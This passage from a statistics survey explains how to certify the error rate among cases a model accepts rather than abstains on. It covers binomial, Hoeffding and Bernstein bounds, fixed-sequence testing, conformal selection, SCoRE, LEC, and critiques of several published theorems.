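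Their experiments are also hard to reconcile with the theorem, which places no condition on the quality of the score. They tested two scores that needed no extra training, the robot model's own confidence and the disagreement among its candidate movements. Neither was closely related to safety. At a 5% target, the share of executed actions that were unsafe stayed within the limit in only 15% and 12% of random data splits, respectively.

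The trained network did much better. In the larger test, the robot carried out 80% of the actions, and the median violation rate among them was 3.1%, compared with 8.6% when it never abstained. The valid limit at that acceptance rate is 6.25%, so the mistake in the theorem makes little practical difference. The thresholds also seem to have been stricter than the formula requires. A violation rate of 3.1% on 80% of the actions is about 2.5% of all decisions, but with 375 calibration decisions and a finely graded score, the formula should give an average of at least 4.5%. A threshold tuned on held-out data without correction had a similar median, 3.4%, but its violation rate varied more from split to split.

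Singh and colleagues also set a separate threshold for each task, since violations were much more common with some objects than others. With a single threshold, the violation rate among executed ketchup-bottle actions was at most 5% in 71% of splits. With separate thresholds, the worst task met that limit in 93% of splits, and the overall acceptance rate fell from 80% to 74%. The theorem for this version has the same gap, because it bounds each task's unsafe executions as a share of all decisions on that task, including those where the robot abstained.

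## How is a threshold certified for the error rate among accepted cases?

To limit the error rate among accepted cases, we have to estimate it from the accepted calibration cases. The usual guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold has a selective risk of at most α. The proofs below require independent cases from one distribution, not merely exchangeable ones.

### One fixed threshold

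If the user fixes the threshold before looking at the calibration cases, the accepted calibration cases are independent draws from the population of accepted cases. If each is either right or wrong, the number of errors among m accepted cases has a binomial distribution whose error probability is the selective risk.

For k observed errors among the accepted cases, the exact binomial bound (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) is the largest error rate at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of at least δ. The threshold passes if this bound is at most α.

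Certifying a 5% error rate with δ = 10% requires at least 45 accepted cases, all of them correct. If the true error rate were 5%, m accepted cases would all be correct with probability 0.95ᵐ, which is 10.5% for m = 44 and 9.9% for m = 45. The requirement rises to 77 cases with one error and 105 with two. Only accepted cases count, so a threshold that accepts a tenth of all cases requires about 450 calibration cases to yield 45 accepted ones.

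Two other bounds work for any loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of a form's fields that a model fills in wrongly. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses them in the following forms, where r is the average loss on the m accepted cases, v is the variance of those losses, and L = ln(2/δ):

- Hoeffding bound: r + √(L/(2m))
- empirical Bernstein bound: r + √(2vL/m) + 7L/(3(m − 1))

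The Hoeffding bound allows for the largest variance that losses between 0 and 1 can have. The Bernstein bound uses the observed variance, and its last term pays for the risk that a small sample makes the variance look too low. (A Hoeffding bound on its own needs only ln(1/δ), but using the same L makes the two comparable.)

The table compares the three bounds for δ = 10%.

| Bound | Error-free cases needed for a 5% target | Upper bound after 20 errors in 400 | Upper bound after 100 errors in 400 |
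|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 45 | 6.7% | 28.0% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 141 | 9.4% | 32.1% |
| Hoeffding | 600 | 11.1% | 31.1% |

In the thousand-question example, a threshold accepted 400 answers, of which 20 were wrong. Its observed selective risk was 5%, but even the exact bound only certifies a risk of at most 6.7%.

### Why choosing the best threshold breaks the bound

Each of these bounds has up to a δ probability of being too low at any one threshold. A user who tries many thresholds and keeps the passing threshold that accepts the most cases tends to pick one where the calibration cases were unusually easy.

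Suppose the score is unrelated to correctness and the true error rate is just above 5% at every threshold, so no threshold should pass a 5% target. A threshold that accepts 45 calibration cases passes if all 45 are correct, which happens about 9.9% of the time. If the user also tries a threshold that accepts 77 cases and allows one error, and another that accepts 105 and allows two, the chance that at least one of the three passes is 17.6%.

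*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that if N independent tests each have at most a δ chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass can reach 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ. Overlap between thresholds lowers this chance, but not to δ, as with repeated checks on a growing record.

### Binary search

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by testing only a few thresholds. Their algorithm sorts the calibration cases by score, sets the threshold at the middle score, and computes the exact binomial bound there. If the bound is below the target, it next tries a threshold that accepts more cases, and otherwise one that accepts fewer. Each step halves the remaining range, so 5,000 cases take 13 steps.

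Each step uses a failure probability of δ/13. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the chance that any of the 13 steps fails should be at most δ. For a target error rate of 5% and δ = 10%, this raises the minimum number of accepted cases needed to certify a threshold, when none of them is an error, from 45 to 95.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that misclassified about 6.5% of them. They used about 5,000 images each for calibration and testing, and set δ to 0.1%.

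| Target | Certified bound | Test error among accepted | Test acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.99% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 5% | 4.91% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues objected to this search. Because selective risk is not monotone, the search can miss the best threshold and accept fewer cases than it could, but the bound still holds. The published algorithm also returns the last threshold it tried, whether or not that threshold passed, along with its bound. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that this bound can be far from the target if the score is poor, so a user has to check it before relying on the target.

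A separate gap in the proof is that it treats the threshold at each step as fixed, but after the first step, the search uses the calibration labels to choose the next threshold. Splitting δ into 13 shares covers only 13 thresholds chosen in advance, and the search could have ended at almost any of the 5,000. The true failure probability may still be close to δ because the thresholds accept many of the same cases, but the union bound over 13 steps does not prove this.

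### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

No correction for testing many settings is needed when the risk is monotone, as the marginal accepted risk is. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) computes an upper bound on the risk at every setting, then picks the least cautious setting for which that bound and the bounds at all more cautious settings are within the target α. The rule can pick a setting whose true risk exceeds α only if the bound fails at the point where the true risk first exceeds α. This happens with probability at most δ, however many other settings the user examines.

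*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) extends this approach to risks that are not monotone, including selective risk. For each threshold, the method tests the hypothesis that the risk is above α, and certifies the threshold if the calibration data give a small enough p-value to reject it. For an error rate, the p-value is the probability of seeing as few errors as were observed, or fewer, if the true rate were exactly α.

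The simplest way to test many thresholds is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ equally among a list of thresholds fixed in advance. With 100 thresholds and δ = 10%, each needs a p-value of at most 0.1%. Certifying a 5% error rate then requires at least 135 accepted calibration cases, even if none are errors. With 1,000 thresholds, it requires at least 180. The correction is valid however much the sets of accepted cases overlap, and the user may choose any threshold that passes, even after comparing them on the same calibration data.

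Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ among the thresholds. Before looking at the calibration data, the user orders the thresholds, normally from most cautious to most generous. The procedure then tests them one by one, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The user can adopt any threshold that passed.

In this invented example, the target is 5% and δ is 10%.

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | p-value | Result |
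|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 3.7% | passes |
| 2 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 2.6% | passes |
| 3 | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 6.5% | passes |
| 4 | 400 | 16 | 4.0% | 21% | fails, so testing stops |
| 5 | 600 | 20 | 3.3% | 3.2% | not tested |

The user adopts the third threshold. The proof that this is safe depends only on the first threshold in the order whose true risk is above α. That threshold is unknown, but the order and the true risks determine it before anyone draws the calibration cases. To certify any threshold with risk above α, the procedure must certify this first one, which happens with probability at most δ. The proof does not require the risk to be monotone.

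Fixed-sequence testing can still miss a better threshold, just as binary search can. In the example, the fifth threshold would have passed and doubled the number of accepted cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues partly address this by starting at several thresholds and dividing δ among them. If the user had planned to start at thresholds 1 and 5, each with a limit of 5%, the procedure would have certified the fifth. The sequence starting at threshold 1 would have stopped one step earlier, because 6.5% is above the new limit.

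A sequence that starts at a threshold accepting too few calibration cases stops immediately and certifies nothing. With a 5% target and δ = 10%, a threshold that accepts fewer than 45 cases fails even if they are all correct. In their ImageNet test, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 of the 5,000 calibration images. Their target was 15%, for which 15 error-free cases are enough.

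### A question-answering system

In *COIN*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) applied the exact and Hoeffding bounds to language models that answer questions. Their formula gives the largest threshold for which the upper bound is within the target at that threshold and at every stricter one. They argue that this makes a Bonferroni correction unnecessary because selective risk usually rises with the threshold.

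That justification is wrong because a guarantee needs more than "usually", but fixed-sequence testing provides a better one. The formula amounts to testing thresholds from the strictest onward and stopping at the first failure. Taken literally, it never certifies a threshold, because the strictest ones accept no calibration cases, so their upper bound is 100% and the first test fails. The method therefore needs a starting threshold fixed in advance. Elsewhere, the paper describes the rule as taking the largest threshold that passes, whether or not the stricter ones pass. This version has the selection problem described above, even if the error rate is nearly monotone.

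The experiments used δ = 5% and 100 random splits of the data into equal calibration and test halves. With a 15% target and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the average error rate among accepted answers was 14.2% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set, and 12.6% on TriviaQA. Both averages are below the target, but they do not show how often individual splits exceeded it.

Wang and colleagues also measured the share of correct answers that the system kept. On CommonsenseQA, with a 15% error target, the exact bound kept 85%, compared with 49% for an earlier method, conformal alignment. But they counted this share as zero in every split where the test error exceeded the target. Conformal alignment controls errors only on average, so it may exceed the target in many splits, and each of those lowers its reported share.

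The same rule probably explains an odd result with another model, Vicuna-13B, where the Hoeffding version scored 92% at a 25% target and the exact version scored 79%. The Hoeffding bound is never lower than the exact one on the same data, so it cannot allow a looser threshold or keep more correct answers. The exact version must have lost points in splits where the test error exceeded the target, which can happen by chance in the test half even when the true risk is within the target.

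### Which bound certifies the most

Kotte compared bounds across eight datasets and six open-weight language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were finding names in text, answering questions, choosing among options, and extracting fields into JSON. At the strict targets of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, there were 716 configurations, each a combination of model, dataset, score and target. They used 60% of each dataset for calibration and δ = 10%.

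Alongside the Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds, Kotte used a betting test, in which an imaginary stake grows as low losses accumulate. The test certifies a threshold once the stake has grown by a factor of 1/δ. Kotte used fixed-sequence testing with all three methods.

| Method | Certified, of 716 | Certified among 88 with low loss variance | Certified among the other 628 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 (7.1%) | 47 | 4 |
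| Empirical Bernstein | 72 (10.1%) | 65 | 7 |
| Betting test | 80 (11.2%) | 72 | 8 |

Bernstein certified every configuration that Hoeffding did, and the betting test certified every configuration that Bernstein did. On the 51 configurations that all three certified, the average abstention rate fell from 7.6% with Hoeffding to 6.9% with Bernstein and 6.2% with betting. No certified threshold had an error rate above its target on the test data. Over five different splits, Hoeffding had one violation in 261 certificates, Bernstein one in 361 and betting one in 409, all from the same configuration.

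The choice of bound mattered much less than the task. Most configurations failed under every method, mainly because the models were wrong far more often than the target allowed. The average base risk was 3% for JSON extraction but 80% for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

The differences between the methods also reflect where the testing started. Kotte began each sequence at the strictest grid point that accepted at least 20 calibration cases. At a 10% target, even an error-free sample needs 150 accepted cases to pass the Hoeffding bound, 71 to pass Bernstein and 49 to pass the betting test. The sequence stopped at once unless the first threshold accepted that many. Starting at a looser threshold would probably have helped Hoeffding the most. But at a 5% target, the Hoeffding bound could not have certified any threshold for JSON extraction, because it requires 600 accepted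 cases even with no errors and that calibration set had only 360.

Kotte also tried the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, the standard choice in *Learn then Test* for losses that are not simply right or wrong. It needs only 22 error-free cases at a 10% target, and it certified 94 of the 716 configurations, including all those certified by the other methods. Over the five splits, 6 of its 479 certified thresholds (1.3%) exceeded their targets on the test data, well within the allowed 10%. Kotte kept the other three methods as the main ones because their thresholds rarely exceeded their targets, but a user who has accepted a 10% failure probability gains little from that extra caution.

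### Why the order reverses at looser targets

At looser targets, the Hoeffding bound overtook the Bernstein bound. With a 30% target, Hoeffding certified 42 of 179 configurations, the betting bound 41 and Bernstein 35. With a 40% target, Hoeffding certified 57, the betting bound 55 and Bernstein 48.

Bernstein's bound includes a term that Hoeffding's lacks, 7L/(3(m − 1)), which does not depend on the losses. At strict targets, a passing threshold has few errors and so a low variance, and the reduction in the variance term outweighs this extra term. If each case is right or wrong, an error rate of r gives a variance of r(1 − r). This is 0.0475 at a 5% error rate but 0.1875 at 25%, close to the maximum of 0.25 that Hoeffding's bound assumes. At 25%, the variance term is therefore reduced only a little, while the extra term stays the same.

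In one of Kotte's cases, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered TriviaQA questions, and 21.6% of its 222 accepted calibration answers were wrong. The Hoeffding bound on the error rate was 29.8%, just below the 30% target, while the Bernstein bound was 31.6%, which exceeded it.

Kotte derived the target above which such a reversal becomes possible. With δ = 10%, this target is lowest at 88 accepted cases, at 16.9%. It rises to about 21% at 400 cases and approaches 50% as the sample grows, because the extra term shrinks faster than the others. With fewer than 35 cases, Bernstein is always looser than Hoeffding. The reversal is a weakness of this particular Bernstein formula, since Hoeffding–Bentkus passes whenever Hoeffding does. When each answer is either right or wrong, the exact binomial bound is tighter still, so there is no reason to choose between Hoeffding and Bernstein.

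### Certifying the acceptance rate and usefulness as well

A certified threshold can still be useless if it accepts very few cases. In *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Yu and Liu (2026) jointly certify a selective risk of at most α, an acceptance rate above a user-set floor, and a lower bound on the system's utility, defined as the average value gained from accepted cases minus a penalty for abstentions.

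Selective risk is awkward to bound because it is a ratio, and both its parts vary from sample to sample. Yu and Liu avoid the division by giving each case the value

Z = A × (loss − α),

where A is 1 for an accepted case and 0 for an abstention. As long as the system accepts some cases, the selective risk is at most α exactly when the mean of Z is at most zero. With a 5% target, each accepted error adds 0.95, each accepted correct answer subtracts 0.05, and abstentions add nothing. If a threshold accepts 400 of 1,000 cases and 8 are wrong, the total is 7.6 − 19.6 = −12, so the mean of Z is −0.012. The threshold passes if an empirical Bernstein bound on the mean is still no higher than zero.

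The Bernstein bound suits systems that abstain often. Most values of Z are then zero, so Z has low variance, which makes the bound tighter. As the acceptance floor f falls, the margin needed for the selective risk grows roughly as 1/√f, compared with 1/f in a similar construction based on Hoeffding's inequality.

The system may have two settings, one for how cautious its output is and one for when to abstain. The user fixes a list of candidate pairs of settings before using the calibration cases. For each pair, the algorithm computes the bound on Z, a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the acceptance rate, and a Bernstein-type lower bound on utility. It divides δ among all the pairs and bounds, so that all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. Among the pairs whose bounds meet the risk and acceptance limits, it picks the one with the highest lower bound on utility. If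 no pair meets the limits, it returns "infeasible".

The theorem requires at least 32 ln(32M/δ)/f calibration cases, where M is the number of pairs and f is the acceptance floor. For 35 pairs, δ = 10% and a 10% acceptance floor, that is 2,984 cases. Yu and Liu need this condition to show that pairs which beat the limits by a wide enough margin will pass. The proof that a passing pair is safe does not use it. They acknowledge that the required risk margin was larger than α in their main experiments, so the guarantee that such pairs will pass was uninformative there. The limits on risk, acceptance and utility were unaffected.

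The certificate's advantage over other methods depends on the task. On ImageNet, its risk bounds were about ten times tighter than those of a valid alternative, except at the highest acceptance rates, where the two were equally tight. On COCO, where the task was to label the pixels of everyday photographs, it could certify a range of acceptance rates 22 percentage points wider than a Hoeffding-based method could. The simpler Hoeffding-based method did better on ADE20K, another pixel-labelling dataset, where each image counted only as a success or a failure.

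## Can the accepted error rate be controlled in expectation?

Guarantees that hold with probability 1 − δ require extra abstentions. A user might settle for a weaker guarantee, that the error rate among accepted cases is at most α on average, just as conformal risk control bounds the average loss over all cases. Methods that decide on a whole batch of new cases at once can provide a version of this guarantee under little more than exchangeability, but it is much harder to provide when cases are handled one at a time.

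### Conformal selection

One shortcut is to accept an output whenever it is the only member of a high-coverage prediction set. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, tried this on a drug-discovery dataset in which only 3% of the molecules were active against an HIV target. They selected the molecules whose 90% prediction set contained only the label "active", and about 80% of those were inactive. With 99% sets, more than 35% of the selected molecules were still inactive. The sets had the right coverage, but coverage is an average over all molecules and does not limit the error rate among the few that a user selects.

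Their own method, conformal selection, gives each new case a p-value for the claim that its output is wrong (here, that the molecule is inactive). In the version they recommend, ignoring ties,

p = (1 + number of wrong calibration outputs that score at or below the new case) / (n + 1).

Suppose there are 199 calibration cases, so the new case brings the total to 200. If the new output is wrong and its p-value is at most 5%, it must be among the ten lowest-scoring wrong outputs in the 200 cases. The new case is equally likely to be any of the 200, so the probability that its output is wrong and has a p-value of at most 5% is at most 10/200, or 5%.

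An ordinary p-value has a stronger guarantee, that a true null hypothesis gets a p-value below 5% at most 5% of the time. That guarantee can fail here, because if only 10% of outputs are wrong, as many as half of the wrong ones could have p-values below 5%. Accepting a single case whenever p ≤ α therefore controls only the marginal accepted risk. This is the same rule as before, with its limit of nine errors in 199.

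Jin and Candès control the share of errors among accepted cases with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once. With m new cases and a target error share of α, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, and accepts the k cases with the smallest p-values. Suppose there are 999 calibration cases, 100 new cases and a target of 10%. The cutoff for the k-th smallest p-value is then 0.001k.

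| New cases accepted | Wrong calibration outputs scoring as low | Largest p-value accepted | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 0.8% | 2% | yes |
| 40 | 31 | 3.2% | 4% | yes |
| 50 | 50 | 5.1% | 5% | no |
| 60 | 57 | 5.8% | 6% | yes |
| 80 | 120 | 12.1% | 8% | no |

If no larger k passes, the procedure accepts 60 cases. Unlike fixed-sequence testing, it does not stop at the failure at 50.

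The largest accepted p-value estimates the marginal accepted risk, and k/m is the acceptance rate in the batch. Dividing the first by the second estimates the selective risk, which for 60 accepted cases is 5.8% ÷ 60%, or 9.7%. The procedure accepts as many cases as it can while this estimate is at most α.

Jin and Candès proved that the expected share of errors in the accepted batch, called the false discovery rate, is then at most α. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid even though the p-values all depend on the same calibration set. It isn't valid under every kind of dependence, but here an unusual calibration set pushes all the p-values in the same direction, which doesn't break the guarantee. Their main theorem assumes independent cases, and another theorem covers exchangeable cases, such as molecules drawn without replacement from a fixed library.

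The size of the calibration set limits how small a p-value can be. With 99 calibration cases instead of 999, no p-value could be below 1%, so in the example the procedure would have to accept either none of the 100 cases or at least ten.

On the HIV data, the false discovery rate almost exactly matched targets from 11% to 30% in batches of 1,000 molecules. Conformal selection also found many more active molecules than a Bonferroni correction, which requires every accepted p-value to be at most α/m.

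### What the batch average means

Bai and Jin extended the false discovery rate to any loss between 0 and 1 and called the result the selective deployment risk. It is the total loss on accepted cases in a batch divided by the number accepted, averaged over batches, where a batch counts as zero if the system accepts nothing. Selective risk is instead the expected total loss on accepted cases divided by the expected number accepted.

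The difference between the selective risk and the selective deployment risk depends on the batch size. Suppose a fixed threshold accepts 10% of independent cases and 20% of the accepted ones are wrong. The selective risk is 20%, and the selective deployment risk is 20% times the chance that the system accepts at least one case in the batch.

| Cases in batch | Chance of accepting any | Selective deployment risk |
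|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 10 | 65% | 13% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 19.9% |

For a single case, the selective deployment risk equals the marginal accepted risk, so a system that answers each question as it arrives gains nothing from this guarantee. It would have to collect questions into batches to benefit from it. As batches grow, the selective deployment risk approaches the selective risk.

Empty batches can matter even when batches are large. A 5% guarantee allows a method to accept nothing in half its batches and have a 10% error rate in the others. The average error rate in non-empty batches is at most α divided by the probability of accepting anything.

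### E-values for losses of any size

A p-value suits a loss that is either 0 or 1, because it bounds the probability of an event. Many losses are a matter of degree, such as the number of findings that a radiology report gets wrong. For these, Bai and Jin built SCoRE (Selective Conformal Risk control with E-values). It gives each new case a risk-adjusted e-value, which is a number E that is never negative and satisfies

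expected value of E × L ≤ 1,

where L is the unknown loss on that case. A large E is evidence that the loss is small.

The construction starts by pretending that the new loss is known. We choose a threshold T in a way that doesn't depend on the order of the n + 1 cases, and add up the losses of all the cases it accepts. Each case contributes some share of this total, and the shares add up to 1 (or to 0 if there is no loss). Because the cases are exchangeable, the new case's expected share is at most 1/(n + 1). Multiplying the share by n + 1 gives a quantity with an expected value of at most 1, and taking the factor L out of it leaves the e-value:

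E = (n + 1) / (total loss of accepted cases) if T accepts the new case, and 0 otherwise.

Since the new loss is unknown, SCoRE computes E for every value it could take, choosing T separately for each, and keeps the smallest. The result is never larger than the e-value at the true loss, so the bound still holds.

SCoRE controls the marginal accepted risk by accepting a case if E ≥ 1/α. For an accepted case, αE is at least 1, so the loss is at most αE × L. An abstention counts as zero loss, which is also at most αE × L. The expected value of αE × L is at most α, so the marginal accepted risk is too.

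To control the accepted error rate in expectation, SCoRE sets T as high as possible while keeping the total accepted loss at or below α(n + 1). Bai and Jin show that the resulting decisions are identical to those of conformal risk control, so for a single case, e-values provide a new proof for an existing rule.

### From one case to a batch

The e-BH procedure is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values. It finds the largest k for which at least k of the m new cases have an e-value of at least m/(αk), and accepts those cases. With 100 new cases and a 10% target (α = 0.1), accepting 40 requires e-values of at least 25, and accepting 10 requires e-values of at least 100.

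If the procedure accepts k cases, each accepted case has αkE/m ≥ 1, so its contribution to the average accepted loss, L/k, is at most αE × L/m. The average accepted loss is therefore at most α/m times the sum of E × L over all m cases. Each product has an expected value of at most 1, so the selective deployment risk is at most α. The proof holds for any dependence among the e-values.

To fit its e-values to this test, SCoRE sets T to the highest threshold at which the estimated selective risk, computed from the calibration losses and the acceptance rate in the batch, is at most α. If T accepts k cases in the batch, the formula gives each of them an e-value of at least m/(αk), as e-BH requires. The match isn't exact, because T can change with the assumed loss, and keeping the smallest e-value makes SCoRE somewhat too strict. For losses of 0 or 1, assuming that the new loss is 1 is enough,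 and SCoRE then accepts exactly the same cases as conformal selection.

Randomisation can recover some of the lost acceptances. Before the e-BH step, the user divides all the e-values by one random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, or divides each by a separate random number. This can only add cases to the accepted set, and Bai and Jin prove that the guarantee still holds. However, two runs on the same batch may give different decisions.

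The guarantees hold for any score, but a good score lets the system accept more cases. If all accepted cases are equally useful, the best score in large samples is the expected loss given the input. If some are more useful than others, the best ranking for a batch is by (expected loss − α) ÷ expected reward, lowest first. Cases with an expected loss below α come first because accepting them leaves room for riskier ones. Cases above α are then ranked by their expected reward per unit of expected loss above α, highest first.

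### SCoRE in three applications

Bai and Jin tested SCoRE on drug candidates, predictions of how long patients would stay in intensive care, and chest X-ray reports written by a language model. They rescaled every loss to lie between 0 and 1 and repeated each experiment 100 times.

| Task | Loss | Cases in dataset | Calibration cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug candidates | difficulty of making the compound, if it is inactive | 906 | about 270 |
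| Intensive-care stays | squared error of the predicted length | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| X-ray reports | weighted count of wrong findings | 600 | 100 |

Both the marginal accepted risk and the selective deployment risk stayed close to or below their targets on average over the 100 runs. The drug test included a shift between calibration and test compounds, which SCoRE corrected for with estimated weights. The X-ray test is encouraging for small organisations, since 100 calibration reports were enough for useful results. However, the averages don't show how often a single batch of reports exceeded its target.

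Scores that took the reward into account made little difference in these tests, probably because dividing by the reward hardly changed the ranking. Randomisation helped only slightly with the X-ray reports. It helped more in simulations with 1,000 calibration cases and batches of 100, where SCoRE without it was well below its target.

In the same simulations, SCoRE accepted far more cases than methods based on Hoeffding and Rademacher bounds. The comparison overstates SCoRE's advantage, because those methods are designed to give a guarantee that holds with high probability and use bounds that must hold at all thresholds simultaneously.

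### Choosing the target afterwards

Conformal selection requires the user to choose α in advance. If it then accepts only three of 100 cases, the user will be tempted to try a higher α, but the original guarantee does not cover an α chosen after seeing the results.

E-values let a user set the error level after seeing the results, as Zhu (2026) does for conformal selection in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*. The e-BH proof shows that a user can accept any k of m cases and report an error level of m/(ke), where e is the smallest e-value among the accepted cases. For example, if the user accepts 40 of 100 cases and the smallest e-value is 25, the reported level is 10%. If the user accepts 60 instead and the smallest e-value falls to 8, the level rises to 21%.

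No matter how the user picks the cases, the actual average loss divided by the reported level is at most 1 in expectation. This is weaker than a bound at each level, because batches with a reported level of 10% may have an average error rate above 10%. The e-values also have to suit several levels, but SCoRE's are zero for every case above T, so they are of little use to a user who later wants to accept more cases.

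In Zhu's experiments, the post-hoc method consistently met the usefulness requirements the user set, while ordinary conformal selection did not. Its estimates of the error share were reliable, and it controlled the false discovery rate about as well as ordinary conformal selection did.

### Turning the ratio into an average

Large batches are not always practical, so researchers have also tried to bound the selective risk itself in expectation. They can avoid the ratio as Yu and Liu did, by requiring

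expected value of A × (L − α) ≤ 0,

where A is 1 for an accepted case and 0 for an abstention. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, used this condition to seek a guarantee in expectation. Their rule (short for linear expectation constraint) takes the highest threshold at which

(number of accepted calibration errors) + 1 ≤ α × (number of accepted calibration cases).

At a 5% target, a threshold that makes no errors needs 20 accepted cases, compared with 45 under the exact binomial bound at δ = 10%. A threshold that makes one error needs 40, compared with 77 under the binomial bound.

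According to a theorem in the LEC paper, an accepted output is wrong with probability at most α when the cases are exchangeable. The proof treats the new case as interchangeable with the calibration cases even after the threshold is set, but the threshold depends on the calibration cases and not on the new one. Conformal risk control handles this problem by using a loss that is monotone in the threshold, but A × (L − α), like the selective risk, is not monotone.

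The theorem is false as stated. Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong, the score is a random number, and the target error rate is 5%. There is a 12% chance that the 20 lowest-scoring calibration outputs are all correct, so the rule will sometimes accept new cases. Whether a new output is wrong is independent of its score and of the calibration cases. Accepted outputs are therefore wrong 10% of the time, twice the target.

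No other rule can fix this without abstaining almost always. With a useless score, any rule that ever accepts has a selective risk equal to the base risk. A rule that kept the selective risk at or below 5% for every population would therefore always have to abstain in this one. Since this population could produce any pattern of right and wrong calibration outputs, including a perfect record, the rule would have to abstain whatever the calibration data were. Bai and Jin cite the difficulty of controlling such a risk without assumptions as a reason for defining theirs over batches.

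High-probability certificates avoid the problem because they are allowed to fail with probability δ. Conformal selection avoids it by counting the error rate of an empty batch as zero. In the counterexample, it would have to leave at least half of its batches empty, and the non-empty batches would still have an average error rate of 10%.

### LEC in practice

LEC's missing proof matters much less when the score is informative and there are thousands of calibration cases. Wang and colleagues tested LEC on 10,000 questions from CommonsenseQA and 8,000 from TriviaQA, calibrating on half of each set and averaging over 500 random splits. On CommonsenseQA, with a 5% target, the average error rate among accepted answers from OpenChat-3.5 was 4.97%.

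On TriviaQA, with the same target and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, LEC kept 71.9% of the correct answers. The exact binomial bound, which COIN also uses, kept 62.4%. Part of this gain comes from the fact that LEC's guarantee holds only on average.

LEC can also route questions between two models. If the first model's score is too high, the question goes to the second model, and if the second model's score is also too high, the system abstains. LEC has to choose both thresholds together, counting errors and acceptances across the whole system. When Wang and colleagues instead calibrated each model separately at the same target, the system's error rate was too high. The second model receives only the questions the first passed on, which may be harder than those used to calibrate it.

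In one test on CommonsenseQA with a 5% target, Qwen2.5-3B alone accepted 20.3% of questions. Adding LLaMA-3.1-8B as the second model raised this to 33.9%. But LLaMA-3.1-8B alone accepted 33.4%, so the main benefit of using both was that the smaller model handled about half of the accepted questions.

### Stability in place of monotonicity

The stability approach to non-monotone losses, which corrects for how much one case can change the chosen setting, also applies to selective risk. Imagine choosing the threshold from all n + 1 cases, including the new one, so that the average of A × (L − α) is at most zero. Now judge each case by the threshold chosen from the other n cases instead. Let β be a bound on how much this raises the average in expectation. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new case has the same expected result as any other case judged in this way, so

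expected value of A × (L − α) ≤ β.

This doesn't mean that the selective risk is at most α + β. Moving α to the other side and dividing by the acceptance rate gives

selective risk ≤ α + β ÷ acceptance rate.

If β is 0.006, the possible excess is 0.75 percentage points at an acceptance rate of 80%, but 6 points at 10%.

Lowering the target from α to α − β throughout is therefore not enough, because with the same β the bound becomes α − β + β ÷ acceptance rate, which is above α whenever the system abstains at all. The correction works if we instead keep α in the formula and require the average of A × (L − α) to be at most −β, with β measured for this stricter rule. Some threshold must meet that requirement, and abstaining on every case does not, because it makes the average exactly zero.

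The size of β depends mainly on how well the score ranks cases. If it ranks them well, the error rate climbs quickly once the threshold passes the best cut-off. Few thresholds then have an error rate near α, and removing one calibration case moves the chosen threshold only a little. With a poor score, the error rate may stay near α over a long range of thresholds, and one calibration case can determine whether the system accepts hundreds more cases. In the counterexample to LEC's theorem, β is at least 5% of the acceptance rate, so the bound correctly allows for a selective risk of 10%.

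The user doesn't know β and has to estimate it, for example by resampling the calibration cases and repeating the calculation. No one has yet proved that the estimate will be large enough, so the result is weaker than the batch guarantees in this respect.

A selective classification test on ImageNet photographs used 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 90% accuracy among accepted images. The estimate of β was 0.006. Accuracy was very slightly below 90% without a correction and slightly above 90% with one. *Learn then Test* with δ = 10% was considerably more conservative, and its results varied more between calibration sets.

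## How can abstention be combined with prediction sets?

A system with one fixed output per case can lower its error rate only by abstaining, so no rule can guarantee its selective risk when the score is useless. A system that answers with a list of labels can also lower its error rate by making the lists longer. For example, a skin-disease model might refer the hardest photographs to a specialist and list two or three possible conditions for the rest. Even with a useless score, long enough lists contain the right label as often as the user requires, though they may have to include every label.

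The user then chooses both the score threshold for accepting a case and the length of the lists. The threshold affects which past cases are suitable for calibrating the lists.

### Why lists calibrated on all cases go wrong

*Conformalized Large-Scale Selective Inference with Informative and Trustworthy Prediction Sets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 30 photographs, each of a vehicle, an aircraft or a bird. Each photograph gets a prediction set, which is a list of possible labels. The sets aim for 90% coverage, and 3 of the 30 miss the true label. Nine sets contain all three classes and are therefore uninformative, so the system abstains on those photographs. A set containing every class cannot miss, so all three misses are among the remaining 21 sets, where the miss rate is 14.3% instead of the original 10%.

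Selection can also leave the lists longer than necessary. Suppose lists with 90% coverage miss the true answer in 4% of 700 easy cases and 24% of 300 hard ones. If the system abstains on the hard cases, the remaining lists miss only 4% of the time, so shorter lists could still meet a 10% target.

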